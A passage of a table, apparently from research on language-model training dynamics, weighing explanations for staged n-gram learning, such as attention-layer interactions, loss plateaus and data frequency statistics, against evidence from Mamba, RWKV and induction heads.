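| Interactions built up by attention layers | The interaction degree rises as more layers become active | Mamba and RWKV show the same n-gram order without attention | Can't be the general cause; may explain particular circuits |
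| Pauses at lower-order solutions | Long plateaus and sudden drops | The average loss is smooth; single tokens, induction heads and syntactic attention show drops; some circuits form gradually | Plausible for individual patterns; fails for whole orders |
| Statistics of the data | Changing the frequencies changes the stages; scarce patterns come late | More even frequencies weaken the frequency phase; induction heads depend on both tokens and steps | Strong support as one cause; not sufficient alone |
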